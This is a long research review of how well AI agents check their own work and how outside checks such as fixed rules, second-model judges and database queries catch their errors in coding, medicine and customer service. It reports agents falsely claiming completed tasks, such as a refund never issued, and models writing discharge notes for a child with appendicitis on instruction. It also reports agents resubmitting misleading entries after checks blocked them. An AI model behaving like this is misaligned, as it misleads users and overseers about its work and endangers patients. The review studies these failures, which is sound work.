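In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) report a trial that included more than half of the analysts who assess national risks such as floods, wars and pandemics for one European country. The 40-minute training consisted of a talk on biases and the racing-team case, this time as a group exercise. Confirmation bias fell after the training among both the analysts and a comparison group of master's students. Before the training, the analysts were already less biased than the students, including on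 questions outside their field.

But the researchers compared each group's scores before and after the same session, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice. After training, the analysts still gave biased answers to more than a third of the questions. The experiment also did not test whether their forecasts became more accurate, which is what a government would want to know.

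A lower bias score may mean little for patients, as a rough calculation shows. Tung and Melchiorre cite one study that attributed 32% of misdiagnoses in internal medicine to cognitive errors, and another in which such errors contributed to as many as 92% of misdiagnoses in emergency medicine. If training reduced these errors by 35%, as the first game reduced bias scores after eight weeks, it would prevent between 11 and 32 of every 100 misdiagnoses. This assumes that every cognitive error comes from a bias the training covered, and that doctors apply the lesson as well on a busy shift as in the test. If only a quarter of the effect carried over to clinical work, the training would prevent between 3 and 8.

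## Experiments in which AI systems check their own work

Unlike a debiasing lesson, a scaffold's prompt to reconsider doesn't depend on anyone remembering it. But the prompt helps only if the model can tell whether its work is good. Researchers have tested this by having models estimate their chances of success, look for faults, hold back answers when unsure, and argue with themselves in several roles. Developers have released newer models since these experiments, so the percentages below may not hold for current systems.

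### A second copy of the model as reviewer

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems that usually require changes to several files. The agents ran on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A separate agent using the same model then estimated the chance that the finished change (the patch) was correct. This reviewer could read the task, the code and the patch, but could not run anything. The benchmark's own tests determined whether the patch had succeeded.

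| Model | Patches that succeeded | Estimate before the work | Estimate after an ordinary review | Estimate after a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

The percentages are averages, and the figures in brackets are AUROC scores. AUROC is the chance that a checker ranks a randomly chosen failure as more suspect than a randomly chosen success, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect checker scores 1.

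Every average estimate was far too high, but the low AUROC scores are the bigger problem. A user could adjust for a reviewer that was always 40 points too optimistic, but could do little with one that gave good and bad patches nearly the same ratings. The AUROC scores are imprecise because there were only 100 tasks, and GPT-5.2-Codex's score after an ordinary review could plausibly be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.70.

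Reviewers that had seen the finished patch did slightly worse than those that estimated the probability of success beforehand, though the difference could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The estimate before the work was 45%, because the agent would need the exact name of a setting in another program and had nowhere to look it up. The reviewer of the finished patch passed over this possible knowledge gap, found that the logic seemed sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

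A time-out triggered by doubt would depend on estimates made partway through the work. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, which was below its true success rate. But it fell slightly more in runs that succeeded than in runs that failed, and GPT's estimates fell about equally in both. With either model, a scaffold that called a time-out whenever the estimate dropped would have interrupted successful runs as readily as failed ones. Gemini's estimates, however, became more informative, with AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point.

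Favouritism towards a model's own work does not explain the overconfidence. In a small comparison, the GPT and Gemini reviewers both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, and both were too optimistic about both sets. Overconfidence also occurs in tasks other than checking patches. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, list overconfidence in weak hypotheses among the failings of a GPT-5 agent that attempted AI research and improved on existing methods in only one of 15 runs.

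### What a search for bugs changes

In another version of the review, the prompt told the reviewer that its job was to find problems. One patch that failed was supposed to make a library website return a new identifier for each book. The ordinary reviewer considered it a sensible one-line addition and rated it 85%. The bug-seeking reviewer read further, found that later code would still leave the identifier out, and rated it 25%. Across the three models, the share of failed patches rated 70% or higher fell from 72% to 45%.

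GPT-5.2-Codex's apparent improvement in catching errors came mostly from giving lower estimates overall. The bug-seeking prompt lowered its estimates by an average of 12 points for failed patches and 11 points for successful ones. Suppose the ordinary review rates a bad patch at 80% and a good patch at 78%, and the new prompt lowers each rating by 11 points. An owner who accepts anything rated 70% or higher would accept both patches under the ordinary review and reject both under the new prompt. She could get the same result by keeping the ordinary review and raising her threshold to 81%. The bad patch would still be rated higher than the good one, so the search for bugs would not help her tell them apart.

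Kaddour and colleagues confirmed this by rescaling GPT's ordinary estimates with a standard statistical method. Rescaling cut the average gap between the stated and actual success rates from 42 percentage points to 1, whereas the bug-seeking prompt cut it only to 30. But a reviewer that gave every patch a 35% chance of success would also have almost no gap, and its estimates would be useless for choosing which patches to inspect.

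For the other two models, the prompt may have improved detection. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points for failed patches and 5 for successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. Either difference could be due to chance (P = 0.18 and 0.09). The bug-seeking reviewers also took about 23 steps instead of 13 and cost more than twice as much to run. The extra work might explain any gain, as with the cardiology trainees who spent longer checking when they had a checklist.

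These results all depend on the benchmark's tests being right. In July 2026 an OpenAI audit judged about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks to be broken, so some of the recorded failures may have been good patches that faulty tests rejected. If 30 of the 100 tasks were broken and every agent failed them for this reason, GPT would have succeeded on 50% of the remaining 70, Claude on 39% and Gemini on 31%. If the models' average estimates on those 70 tasks were similar to their averages across all 100, all three would still have been overconfident, by 22 to 46 points.

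Faulty tests would also make the reviewers look worse at detecting errors than they were. If 30 of GPT's 65 recorded failures were in fact good patches, and the reviewer rated them like other good patches, its true AUROC would be about 0.65 instead of 0.58. That is better than guessing, but an owner who relied on the reviewer would still let many bad patches through.

### Models that answer when they should not

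Besides reviewing its finished work, an uncertain model can decline to answer. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, took 990 multiple-choice questions from two collections of medical exam questions and removed the correct option from half of them. They tested DeepSeek R1, Grok 3, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every prompt allowed the models to abstain. A cautionary version added that they must abstain unless highly confident, and that withholding judgement was always safer than guessing.

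The researchers also used open questions, some designed to draw out unsafe advice, with marking criteria written by doctors. The table gives the average share of cases in which the five models answered inappropriately.

| Type of question | Ordinary prompt | Cautionary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice with the right option removed | 70% | 48% |
| Open health questions | 30% | 23% |
| Questions designed to draw out unsafe advice | 78% | 65% |

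The cautionary prompt lowered four models' accuracy by an average of one percentage point on the multiple-choice questions that still had a correct option. Grok 3's accuracy fell more. Its rate of inappropriate answers also fell by far the most, from about 74% to 32%, which greatly lowered the group's average. The other four models still answered about 52% of the unanswerable questions under the cautionary prompt.

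For those four models, the prompt prevented about 18 wrong answers per 100 unanswerable questions and lost one right answer per 100 answerable ones. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the prompt would be worth using whenever more than about 5% of questions had no right option. It is also free, so there is little reason to leave it out. But like a time-out that people take only when they have doubts, it can't stop a confident error.

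The 70% figure may be somewhat too high. In a question about the best treatment, removing the best option can leave another that a doctor would accept, and choosing that option would not be a serious mistake.

On the open questions, models did worst when a question lacked important details but contained no sign of danger. They answered 73% to 96% of these without asking for more information. When a question lacked details but contained signs of an emergency, they answered inappropriately 5% to 36% of the time. The models were more cautious when a case sounded alarming, but a case can sound harmless because the patient has left something out.

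Handler and colleagues set a strict standard for the harmless-sounding questions, counting a direct answer as premature closure even if it contained sensible general advice. Two of the tested models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, also served as judges. The main results use GPT-5.4's judgements, and GPT-5.4 performed best on the open questions. The two judges agreed fairly well, which makes bias less of a worry but doesn't rule it out.

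Some of the unsafe answers came from following an instruction rather than from failing to recognise a disease. One request described a five-year-old with fever and classic signs of appendicitis, then told the model to write notes sending the child home with antibiotics. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 3 complied under both prompts, and some of the replies named appendicitis as the most likely diagnosis. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. A prompt about uncertainty is unlikely to fix this, because the models could identify the right diagnosis and followed the instruction anyway.

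### Models that have to ask for the facts

Exam questions supply the facts that a clinician would have to look for. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 20 difficult blood-cancer cases. In each of three rounds, a model could request one piece of information at a time before giving a diagnosis and a treatment plan. The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, which contained genetic results needed to choose a treatment.

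Of 323 first diagnoses that were not fully correct, 212 were still not fully correct at the end. Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of its 14 such diagnoses, while Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight and Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six. These counts are small, but they suggest that some newer models can abandon a wrong first diagnosis when new results arrive.

Braitsch and colleagues attribute much of the persistence of wrong diagnoses to anchoring. But the last round also required a more exact answer than the first. About half of the diagnoses that were fully correct at first lost marks by the end, usually because the model named the right disease but not the subtype. Some of the wrong diagnoses may have stayed wrong for the same reason.

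Models that obtained more of the information were also more accurate (a correlation of 0.69). A scaffold could therefore give an agent a content checklist of the tests relevant to a suspected disease and require it to consider each one. The correlation doesn't prove that this would work, because better models may simply request more information. Still, a checklist could help the model find a specific gap, such as a missing genetic result, which a general instruction to be careful would not identify.

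### Rechecks during a model's reasoning

According to Kaddour and colleagues, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Jie Huang and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and often performed worse when they tried. The Dublin medical students had similar trouble with structured reflection.

Developers have since used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching right answers, to train models that write out long chains of reasoning. These models often recheck their steps without any prompt from the scaffold. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined how often this rechecking finds a real error. It studied four fairly small models on mathematics problems: Qwen3-8B, QwQ-32B, gpt-oss-20b and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. A larger model, GPT-5, labelled each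 reasoning step.

Reflections on earlier work often made up a third or more of the steps. In Qwen3-8B's reasoning, about half of these reflections rechecked a particular result, and the rest reconsidered the approach. Between 85% and 95% of the rechecks only confirmed what the model had already written, so about one in ten found an error. In a separate collection of 10,000 rechecks, mostly of older competition problems, about 30% found an error. The rate evidently depends on the problems or on how the researchers selected the rechecks.

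Rechecks can still be useful when this rate is low. If 95% of a model's steps are right, even a perfect checker will confirm 95% of them. A better measure is how many errors would survive without rechecking. Long and colleagues tested this in three of the models by inserting a sentence at the start of each recheck saying that the result needed no further checking.

| Model | Accuracy with rechecks | Accuracy with rechecks suppressed | Accuracy with only unpromising rechecks suppressed |
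|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0% | 79.6% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | 66.7% | 64.2% | 65.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | 81.2% | 83.5% |

Suppressing all rechecks made the reasoning 11% to 13% shorter and lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points. The rechecks therefore removed about 7% to 9% of the errors that would otherwise have remained, slightly more than the 5% removed when the physicians in Bern took a second look. The true benefit may be a little larger, because the models sometimes restarted a recheck that had been suppressed.

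The last column shows results for a version that looked up similar earlier rechecks and suppressed the new one only if those had rarely found anything. This kept most of the reduction in length with little or no loss of accuracy, so many of the rechecks were unnecessary. Nor were rechecks reserved for the hardest problems, since the highest share of reflective steps was on one of the easier sets.

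The claim in the 2023 title is now too strong, because these models correct some of their own mistakes without outside feedback. But the benefit is small, and mathematics is a favourable test because the problem contains everything a model needs to redo a calculation and compare the two results. If a payment company changes its format, though, the shop owner's agent can't discover this by rereading its own code.

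### One model in several roles

Microsoft's MAI-DxO is a more elaborate form of self-checking, in which a single model plays a panel of five doctors (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*). One doctor keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and another chooses tests to distinguish between them. A third, the challenger, looks for anchoring, points out contrary evidence and proposes tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis. A fourth objects to expensive tests that add little. The fifth, Dr. Checklist, checks that test names are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

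Nori and colleagues tested the system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system had to request each finding or test, and another model supplied the answers. Most of the study's detailed results are for OpenAI's o3.

| Version | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of tests and visits |
|---|---|---|
| o3 with a short prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 as a panel | 81.9% | $4,735 |
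| Several o3 panels with a combined answer | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The panel cut o3's costs substantially, but its three-point gain in accuracy was not statistically significant, although combining several panels did produce a significant gain. Most other models gained more from the panel than o3 did, and the average gain across models from several companies was 11 points.

Nori and colleagues partly credit the challenger. They read a selection of cases in which the panel and o3 alone disagreed. They report that the panel often looked for evidence against its leading diagnosis and changed course, while o3 alone seemed to anchor on its first impression. This is weak evidence because they presumably knew which version had been right, and the same kind of hindsight misled Zwaan's physicians.

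In the paper's main example, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 settled on a harmful reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong. In the panel, the doctor who kept the list of diagnoses raised the possibility of a poison in the first round, and the panel asked the patient about hand sanitiser. The right idea came from a broader list at the start, which is closer to what a content checklist does, and the challenger played no part.

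In a transcript of another case, the panel's leading diagnosis for a woman with breathlessness and swelling was an immune disorder called IgG4-related disease. The challenger said that bone involvement would point to a rarer condition, Erdheim-Chester disease, but agreed that a blood test for IgG4-related disease should come first. The test was normal, and the panel then made Erdheim-Chester disease its leading diagnosis. The challenger may have helped to keep the panel considering the alternative, but the leading diagnosis changed only after the panel saw the test result.

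Nori and colleagues credit no particular result to Dr. Checklist, whose work is mostly clerical. They compared five versions of the system, which differ in whether the panel may order tests, whether it has a budget and how many panels take part, but they did not test a version with a role removed. The comparison with o3 alone also changes many things at once, since o3 received only a short prompt with no advice on choosing tests or controlling costs. The eight-hospital study of the surgical checklist had the same problem. Because every patient in the cases was ill, nobody could measure how often a challenger would persuade the panel to diagnose disease in a healthy person.

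*GraphDx* (2026) later tested the panel as a whole. It reports that MAI-DxO improved the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3 but performed badly with the smaller Llama 3.3, and that it ran up high costs. The paper presents a competing system, so its developers have an interest in this result, but it suggests that a model needs a certain level of ability before it can usefully play all five parts.

Studies of other systems come closer to isolating the effect of a challenger. *Thinking Like a Clinician* (2026) describes a diagnostic system for GPT-4.1 mini that its developers built one stage at a time and tested on 1,000 patients with heart disease. Adding a stage that plans the investigation raised accuracy from 75.4% to 86.7%. Then adding a debate between an "angel" and a "devil" left accuracy almost unchanged at 86.3%, although the written reports became more similar to the reference texts. A test on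 1,000 cases is very unlikely to have missed a large benefit from the debate. A debate might still help a system without the planning stage, because there would be more errors to find.

*VeriDx* (2026) removed the parts of a different diagnostic system one by one. Removing its profiles of possible diagnoses harmed performance most. Without a check that explicitly ruled out alternatives, the system explained its reasoning less clearly and planned treatment less well, but the effect on accuracy was smaller. Without a check on whether it was ready to close the case, it was worse at planning investigations and revising its ideas. These results resemble those of the experiments with doctors, in which a list of diseases helped more than questions about their own thinking.

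A result from mathematics is more favourable to using a critic. *ProofLoom* (2026) tested a system that translates research-level mathematics into a form a computer can verify. When its developers removed a role that judged proposed repairs, incorrect repairs rose from one to six in 43 cases, and successes fell from 33 to 29. The counts are small, and they support self-review only if the judge runs on the same model as the rest of the system. The judge may have been useful because checking whether a repair is mathematically valid is a more definite task than looking for flaws in a diagnosis.

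### When the evidence itself is false

Even a model that reviews its work carefully can go wrong if it relies on a false report. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, September 2026) describes a test of agents on copies of everyday websites. The agents attempted each of 519 tasks once on a normal site and once on an altered one. In one type of alteration, the site reported that an action had succeeded when nothing had changed. The six main agents used Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro from Google, GPT-5.4 and its mini version from OpenAI, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 from Anthropic.

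The agents failed 70% of the runs with a forged success message. They also failed about 44% of all tasks on the normal sites, so the forged message probably doesn't account for most of these failures. Its effect is clearer in single cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, successfully returned an item to an online shop on the normal site. On the altered site it submitted the return, received the forged message and declared the task finished without checking the order's status.

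People coped better with the altered sites than the agents did. Across all types of alteration, the agents' success rate fell by an average of 23 percentage points, while human volunteers' fell by 10 on their first attempt at a smaller set of the tasks. The alterations always left some sign that a competent user could find, so the tasks were still possible.

Prompting the agent to reconsider would help little here if it only reread its own record, because the record contains a success message and the agent's conclusion follows from that message. Yin and colleagues suggest that an agent should instead look at the relevant page again before declaring the task finished. For the shop owner's repair, the agent would open the order list after its trial purchase to check that the order was there, instead of relying on the thank-you page shown after payment.

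## Experiments in which something outside the AI agent checks its work

Checking the order list after a trial purchase helps because the shop's database doesn't depend on what the agent believes. A scaffold can add other outside checks before an action takes effect or after the work is finished.

### Six agents writing radiology records

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of outside check in a simulated hospital department. The study ran six agents in October 2026, two using commercial models (Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol) and four using openly released ones (Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-31B, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3). Each agent read a fictional patient's documents and then did one of three jobs: recording whether anyone had told the referring doctor about a finding, drafting the radiology notes for a cancer-team meeting,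 or updating the status of a recommended follow-up scan.

For 43 of the 48 cases, the researchers wrote a second version in which an outside document contained a plausible but misleading statement. For example, one transfer letter gave the wrong side for a collapsed lung. The agents worked through all 91 versions under three set-ups, for a total of 1,638 episodes.

The first set-up had only basic access controls. The second added 11 fixed rules, which the scaffold applied before saving anything. These rules checked, for example, whether a cited report was the current version and belonged to the right examination, and whether the record documented an event the agent claimed had happened. In the third set-up, a second model (Gemma-4-31B) also compared each entry with the patient's documents, looking for overstated certainty, contradictions and missing findings. When a check blocked an entry,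 the agent received the reason and could revise it twice.

A program then compared the saved entries with reference answers that three radiologists had agreed on. An error counted as serious if it could have had immediate consequences for a patient's care.

| Set-up | Serious error, all episodes | Serious error, ordinary cases | Serious error, misleading cases | Task done correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
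| Access controls only | 19.4% | 14.9% | 25.0% | 60.1% |
| With fixed rules | 16.7% | 11.5% | 21.6% | 63.4% |
| With rules and a second model | 13.2% | 8.3% | 17.4% | 64.9% |

The rules and the second model together cut serious errors by about a third, or 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 9.5). The fall with rules alone could be due to chance. These averages across agents are exploratory. In the planned analysis, which treated each agent separately, no agent's improvement was clearly more than chance. The choice of agent mattered more than the checks. With access controls only, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made a serious error in 7.3% of episodes and GLM-5.3 in 27.1%. Another Claude model had helped to draft the cases, which may have favoured Sonnet.

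One episode shows how a fixed rule can work. A CT scan to check a patient's known aneurysm unexpectedly showed a blood clot in the lungs, and nobody had recorded telling the referring doctor. The file also contained a chest X-ray report from the day before, which described fluid around the lung and noted that someone had passed this on by telephone. GLM-5.3 spent nine steps reading the file and then tried to save its summary. In it, the model correctly recorded that there was no evidence of anyone reporting the clot, but also listed the fluid as a finding that someone had communicated in person. A reader might have concluded that the referring doctor already knew the CT results.

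A rule blocked the entry because the cited X-ray report belonged to a different examination. Applying the rule required only a comparison of the two examinations, not medical knowledge. GLM-5.3 deleted the line, filed an urgent request for someone to tell the referring doctor about the clot, and reported that it had finished. With only access controls in place, the same agent never filed the request, a serious omission.

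Blocking an agent's output can also prevent an error by keeping the agent from finishing the work. In the case of the collapsed lung, the checks wrongly blocked MiniMax M3's summary four times. The agent sent a query and never saved the summary, so the episode counted as free of serious errors although the job was unfinished.

### Documents that agents read and misjudged

In the misleading cases, agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the episodes that ended in a serious error and in 83% of those that did not. Of the 268 seriously wrong statements they wrote in these cases, 156 cited the misleading document, and 83 did not cite it but came after the agent had opened it. Only 29 came from an agent that had never opened it, and 21 of those were MiniMax M3's. Most of these errors were therefore misjudgements, and a scaffold that forced agents to open every document would have prevented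 few of them.

Fixed rules can't do much about this, because an entry can cite the current version of a genuine letter about the right patient and still name the wrong lung. A second model can detect that two documents disagree, but it then has to choose which to rely on, as the agent did.

Eminovic and colleagues tested whether a more capable checker would do better by replacing Gemma with Claude Sonnet 5.5 for two of the agents. The estimated rate of serious errors was 2.1 percentage points higher with Sonnet, with a plausible range from 4.3 lower to 8.4 higher. Sonnet blocked about half as many entries as Gemma, and a similar share of its blocks were justified. The researchers suggest that the remaining errors look well supported by the documents, even to a better model. That may be right, but they ran this comparison only once, and the range includes a useful improvement. Sonnet had made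 the fewest serious errors when it did the task itself, but it was not a noticeably better checker.

### How many blocks were justified

With both kinds of check in place, the scaffold blocked 595 entries, of which only 191 (32%) contained an error. By a rough calculation, the checks prevented a serious error in about 34 of 546 episodes, or one for roughly every 18 blocks. An agent can revise an entry in seconds, so the unnecessary blocks did not measurably reduce the number of tasks done correctly. They would matter much more if a doctor had to review each blocked entry.

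Of the 170 episodes with at least one justified block, 41 (24%) still ended in a serious error. In some of these, the agent removed only the claim that triggered the block and resubmitted the misleading content.

The share of justified blocks also depends on how often the agent is wrong. Four of the fixed rules' 35 blocks on Claude Sonnet 5.5's work were justified, compared with 11 of 15 on Gemma's. The type of mistake matters too, but if agents improve while a check's false alarm rate stays the same, a growing share of its blocks will be wrong.

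### Fixed checks before commands and edits

Shell commands, which are typed instructions that tell a computer to run a program, are simpler to check than a patient's file. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested fixed checks on 9,930 commands for 482 programs. Althoubi had deliberately made four-fifths of the commands invalid. The checker tested whether each command was grammatical, whether the program existed, and whether the program's help text listed the options the command used.

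The checker caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The tests for grammar and existence caught half of the errors with no false alarms, because a computer can check both exactly. Every false alarm came from the test of options, because the checker's list of options was incomplete. Althoubi therefore recommends blocking a command only when it fails one of the two exact tests, and issuing a warning when an option looks wrong.

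The proportion of invalid commands was far higher than a working agent would produce. Althoubi also collected 42 commands from a Claude model, and all were valid. If 5% of an agent's 1,000 commands were invalid, the full checker would flag 48 of those 50 and 95 of the 950 valid ones. Only about a third of its flags would be justified, which is close to the figure for the radiology checks.

An invalid command often produces an error message that the agent can read, but an edit in the wrong place may not. Suppose an agent decides to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file, and someone adds a line at the top before the edit goes through. The edit overwrites the wrong lines and the software reports success. Althoubi tested 640 edits to Python files. When edits identified their target by line number, a shift of one line silently corrupted 99.1% of the files. Edits that named a function changed the wrong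 one 12.7% of the time even without a shift, because some files had two functions with the same name.

In the safest method, the agent quoted the code it was replacing, and the software refused the edit unless it found exactly one match. This method never changed the wrong code, but it refused most edits after small changes to the file. Althoubi designed a more flexible version that made one silent error in 8,320 trials and applied about half of the edits to files that had changed. This is a good compromise for most users, since a refused edit only requires another attempt.

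The errors in these tests were artificial, so the percentages may not apply to real agents. The checks also test only whether an action can be carried out as written. If the agent quotes the shop's tax code exactly but replaces it with the wrong rate, the edit still passes.

A fixed check can also run while a model is still reasoning. In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) describe a program they wrote that tests equations numerically as a model produces them. When the two sides of an equation differ, the program deletes everything after the equation and inserts a note giving the two values. The model has to find the correction itself. On 2,700 mathematics problems, the accuracy of three models rose by 1.4, 3.0 and 5.6 percentage points.

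All of the clear gains were in answers where the program found a faulty equation. For the model that improved most, the checks removed 15% of its wrong answers. Models in the earlier experiment removed a smaller share by rechecking their own steps, though they worked on different problems. If a model misreads the question but does the algebra correctly, every equation passes and the program misses the error.

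### When every step passes and the chain is wrong

*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) gives an example of an error that a fixed rule for each step can't express. An agent had to name the son of an Italian navigator who explored the east coast of a continent for England. The question identified the continent only as the one where Ignacio Esparza was born. The right answer was Sebastian Cabot.

The agent's plan had four steps. It first found, correctly, that Esparza was born in Guadalajara, Mexico. It then looked for a navigator connected with that region and wrongly chose Giovanni Battista Caviglia. The third step was to find who had explored the east coast of "the region" from the second step, but that step had produced a person's name. The agent answered James Cook, and the fourth step never produced an answer.

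Each of the first three results passed its checks because it was of the expected type and appeared in a document the agent had retrieved. The fault was in how the plan joined the steps. Afoud and Wu propose another rule, which would compare the type of result one step produces with the type the next step needs. It would have stopped this chain, because the agent passed on a person to a step that needed a region. It would not help if the agent had passed on the wrong region.

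The experiment is too small to show how well such checks work. With fixed checks and no separate plan, a small model answered four of five questions, and it gave the same results when rerun. Without checks, it answered none. But the version with checks also stopped the agent from repeating the same action endlessly, which might explain the whole difference.

Afoud and Wu also describe a useful way to combine rules and models. Their model-based checker flagged an agent that had submitted a blank placeholder as its answer, which all the fixed rules had let through. They then wrote three lines of code to catch the same fault. A developer could use a second model to find errors during testing, turn the common ones into rules, and keep the model for questions that no rule can settle.

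### False claims of completion

False success is an agent's claim to have completed a task that it did not complete. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied it in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The agents used eight families of models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. After each conversation, a program compared the final state of the system with what the task required. In one typical failure, the agent told a customer that a refund of $686 was on its way, but the database had no record of it.

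The agents failed 1,730 times, and 616 of those failures were false successes. False successes made up 45% of failures at the airline and 48% at the shop, or about one in ten of all conversations there. They made up only 3% of failures at the telecoms company, where the simulated customer could check independently whether the agent's work had taken effect.

A second party who can check the result may discourage false claims, or expose them early enough for the agent to correct them. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because the telecoms company was the only setting where the customer could check the result, and it had just 15 false successes. The tasks also differed, since customers there wanted help with faulty devices, and an agent may find it easier to admit that a device is still broken than that it never issued a refund. A fair test would give two groups of agents the same tasks and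 let the customer check the result in only one group.

Advani also asked five models to judge from transcripts, without access to the database, whether the agent had succeeded. The highest AUROC under any of the instructions was 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing. A checklist of five completion criteria made little difference. Judges scored 0.49 to 0.58 with it and 0.48 to 0.58 with a plain question. Giving them the full task specification raised the best score only to 0.63. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success, and the judge that scored 0.64 did not see the closing message.

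A much simpler program did better. Advani trained it on labelled conversations to recognise words and word pairs typical of false success, and it scored 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks outside its training data. If staff could inspect 10% of conversations, this program would lead them to 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, though half of its flags would be false alarms.

The program has to learn the vocabulary of each business. When Advani trained it on the airline and tested it on the shop, or the reverse, its score fell to about 0.7. The result could also be partly circular, because Advani identified false successes by the wording of the agent's final message. But a version that was not given the final message did almost as well, so the program had learned more than the labelling rule.

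Some of this evidence comes from older models. The judges included GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3, and newer judges may read transcripts better, but there is little reason to rely on a transcript when a scaffold can query the database. Advani repeated the study on another benchmark, AppWorld, where false successes made up 76% of the failures in which the agent had reported an outcome. Those agents ran on models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3, so the figure is weak evidence about agents in late 2026.

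### Planted faults in medical records

In Ghafouri's *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), judges performed much better. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs from a simulated medical records system and made 416 faulty copies, each with one planted error. Six models then judged each run. A separate program applied fixed rules, such as requiring a laboratory test before certain orders.

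| Planted fault | Caught by rules | Caught by a majority of six judges |
|---|---|---|
| Required laboratory test skipped | 100% | 95% |
| Order reported but never placed | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong patient | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 100% | 100% |
| Test result ignored | 100% | 85% |
| Test result misreported | 70% | 35% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 0% | 100% |
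| All faults | 71% | 87% |

Rules and judges together caught 97%, because they missed different faults. The rules didn't cover wrong codes, which the judges detected easily. The judges did worst on misreported test results. In nine of the 40 explanations that Ghafouri read, the judge identified that the reported value contradicted the record but still rated the run safe.

The judges also needed to see the record itself. When they saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not tell them from the faulty ones. Seeing the system's responses helped far more than changes to the instructions did, and a safety checklist helped only slightly.

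Planted faults are probably easier to catch than natural ones. A planted fault sits in a run that is otherwise correct, so the surrounding steps often contradict it. An agent tends to build on its own mistakes. If it misidentifies which lung has collapsed, its later entries will be consistent with that error. A researcher who plants faults also chooses the types in advance and can write rules to detect them.

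Ghafouri's unaltered runs support this. The benchmark's grading program accepted 587 of 1,260 runs and rejected the rest. The fixed rules flagged 25% of all the runs but only nine of the accepted ones, which means they flagged about 45% of the rejected runs. That is well below the 71% of planted faults they caught. The comparison is rough, because a run can fail for reasons unrelated to patient safety.

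The 97% also comes without a fair measure of false alarms. Ghafouri had selected the correct runs with the same fixed rules, so the rules could not raise a false alarm on any of them. Ghafouri estimates that if 1% of runs contained a fault, only a quarter of the best single judge's warnings would be right.

### Specific questions for a research agent

A second model can use something like a content checklist to check the work of research agents, which search the web and write up an answer. Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, collected 555 errors that an agent had made on 90 tasks and sorted them into 13 types. Poor choice of sources was the most common problem, followed by faulty reasoning, including premature conclusions.

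Their system, DeepVerifier, compares a summary of the agent's work with this list and writes questions about the weakest points, such as whether a particular source states a particular claim. Another agent looks up the answers, and a judge rates the original conclusion. All these parts used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same model as the agent under test, but the new searches can turn up facts the first agent did not find.

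The published percentages imply a test of 90 answers, 42 of them wrong.

| Method | Wrong answers rejected (of 42) | Right answers rejected (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without new searches | 6 | 0 |
| Agent that rechecks the whole task | 20 | 3 |
| DeepVerifier | 30 | 10 |

Specific questions uncovered more errors than a general recheck, just as lists of diagnoses helped doctors more than questions about bias. But the specific questions also led DeepVerifier to reject seven more correct answers, so it classified only three more answers correctly overall. It is most useful when missing an error does more harm than retrying unnecessarily. Wan and colleagues report that when agents used its feedback to try again, accuracy rose by 8% to 11% on difficult sets of questions. The model is old, and newer agents may make different errors from those on the list.

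### Errors that different models share

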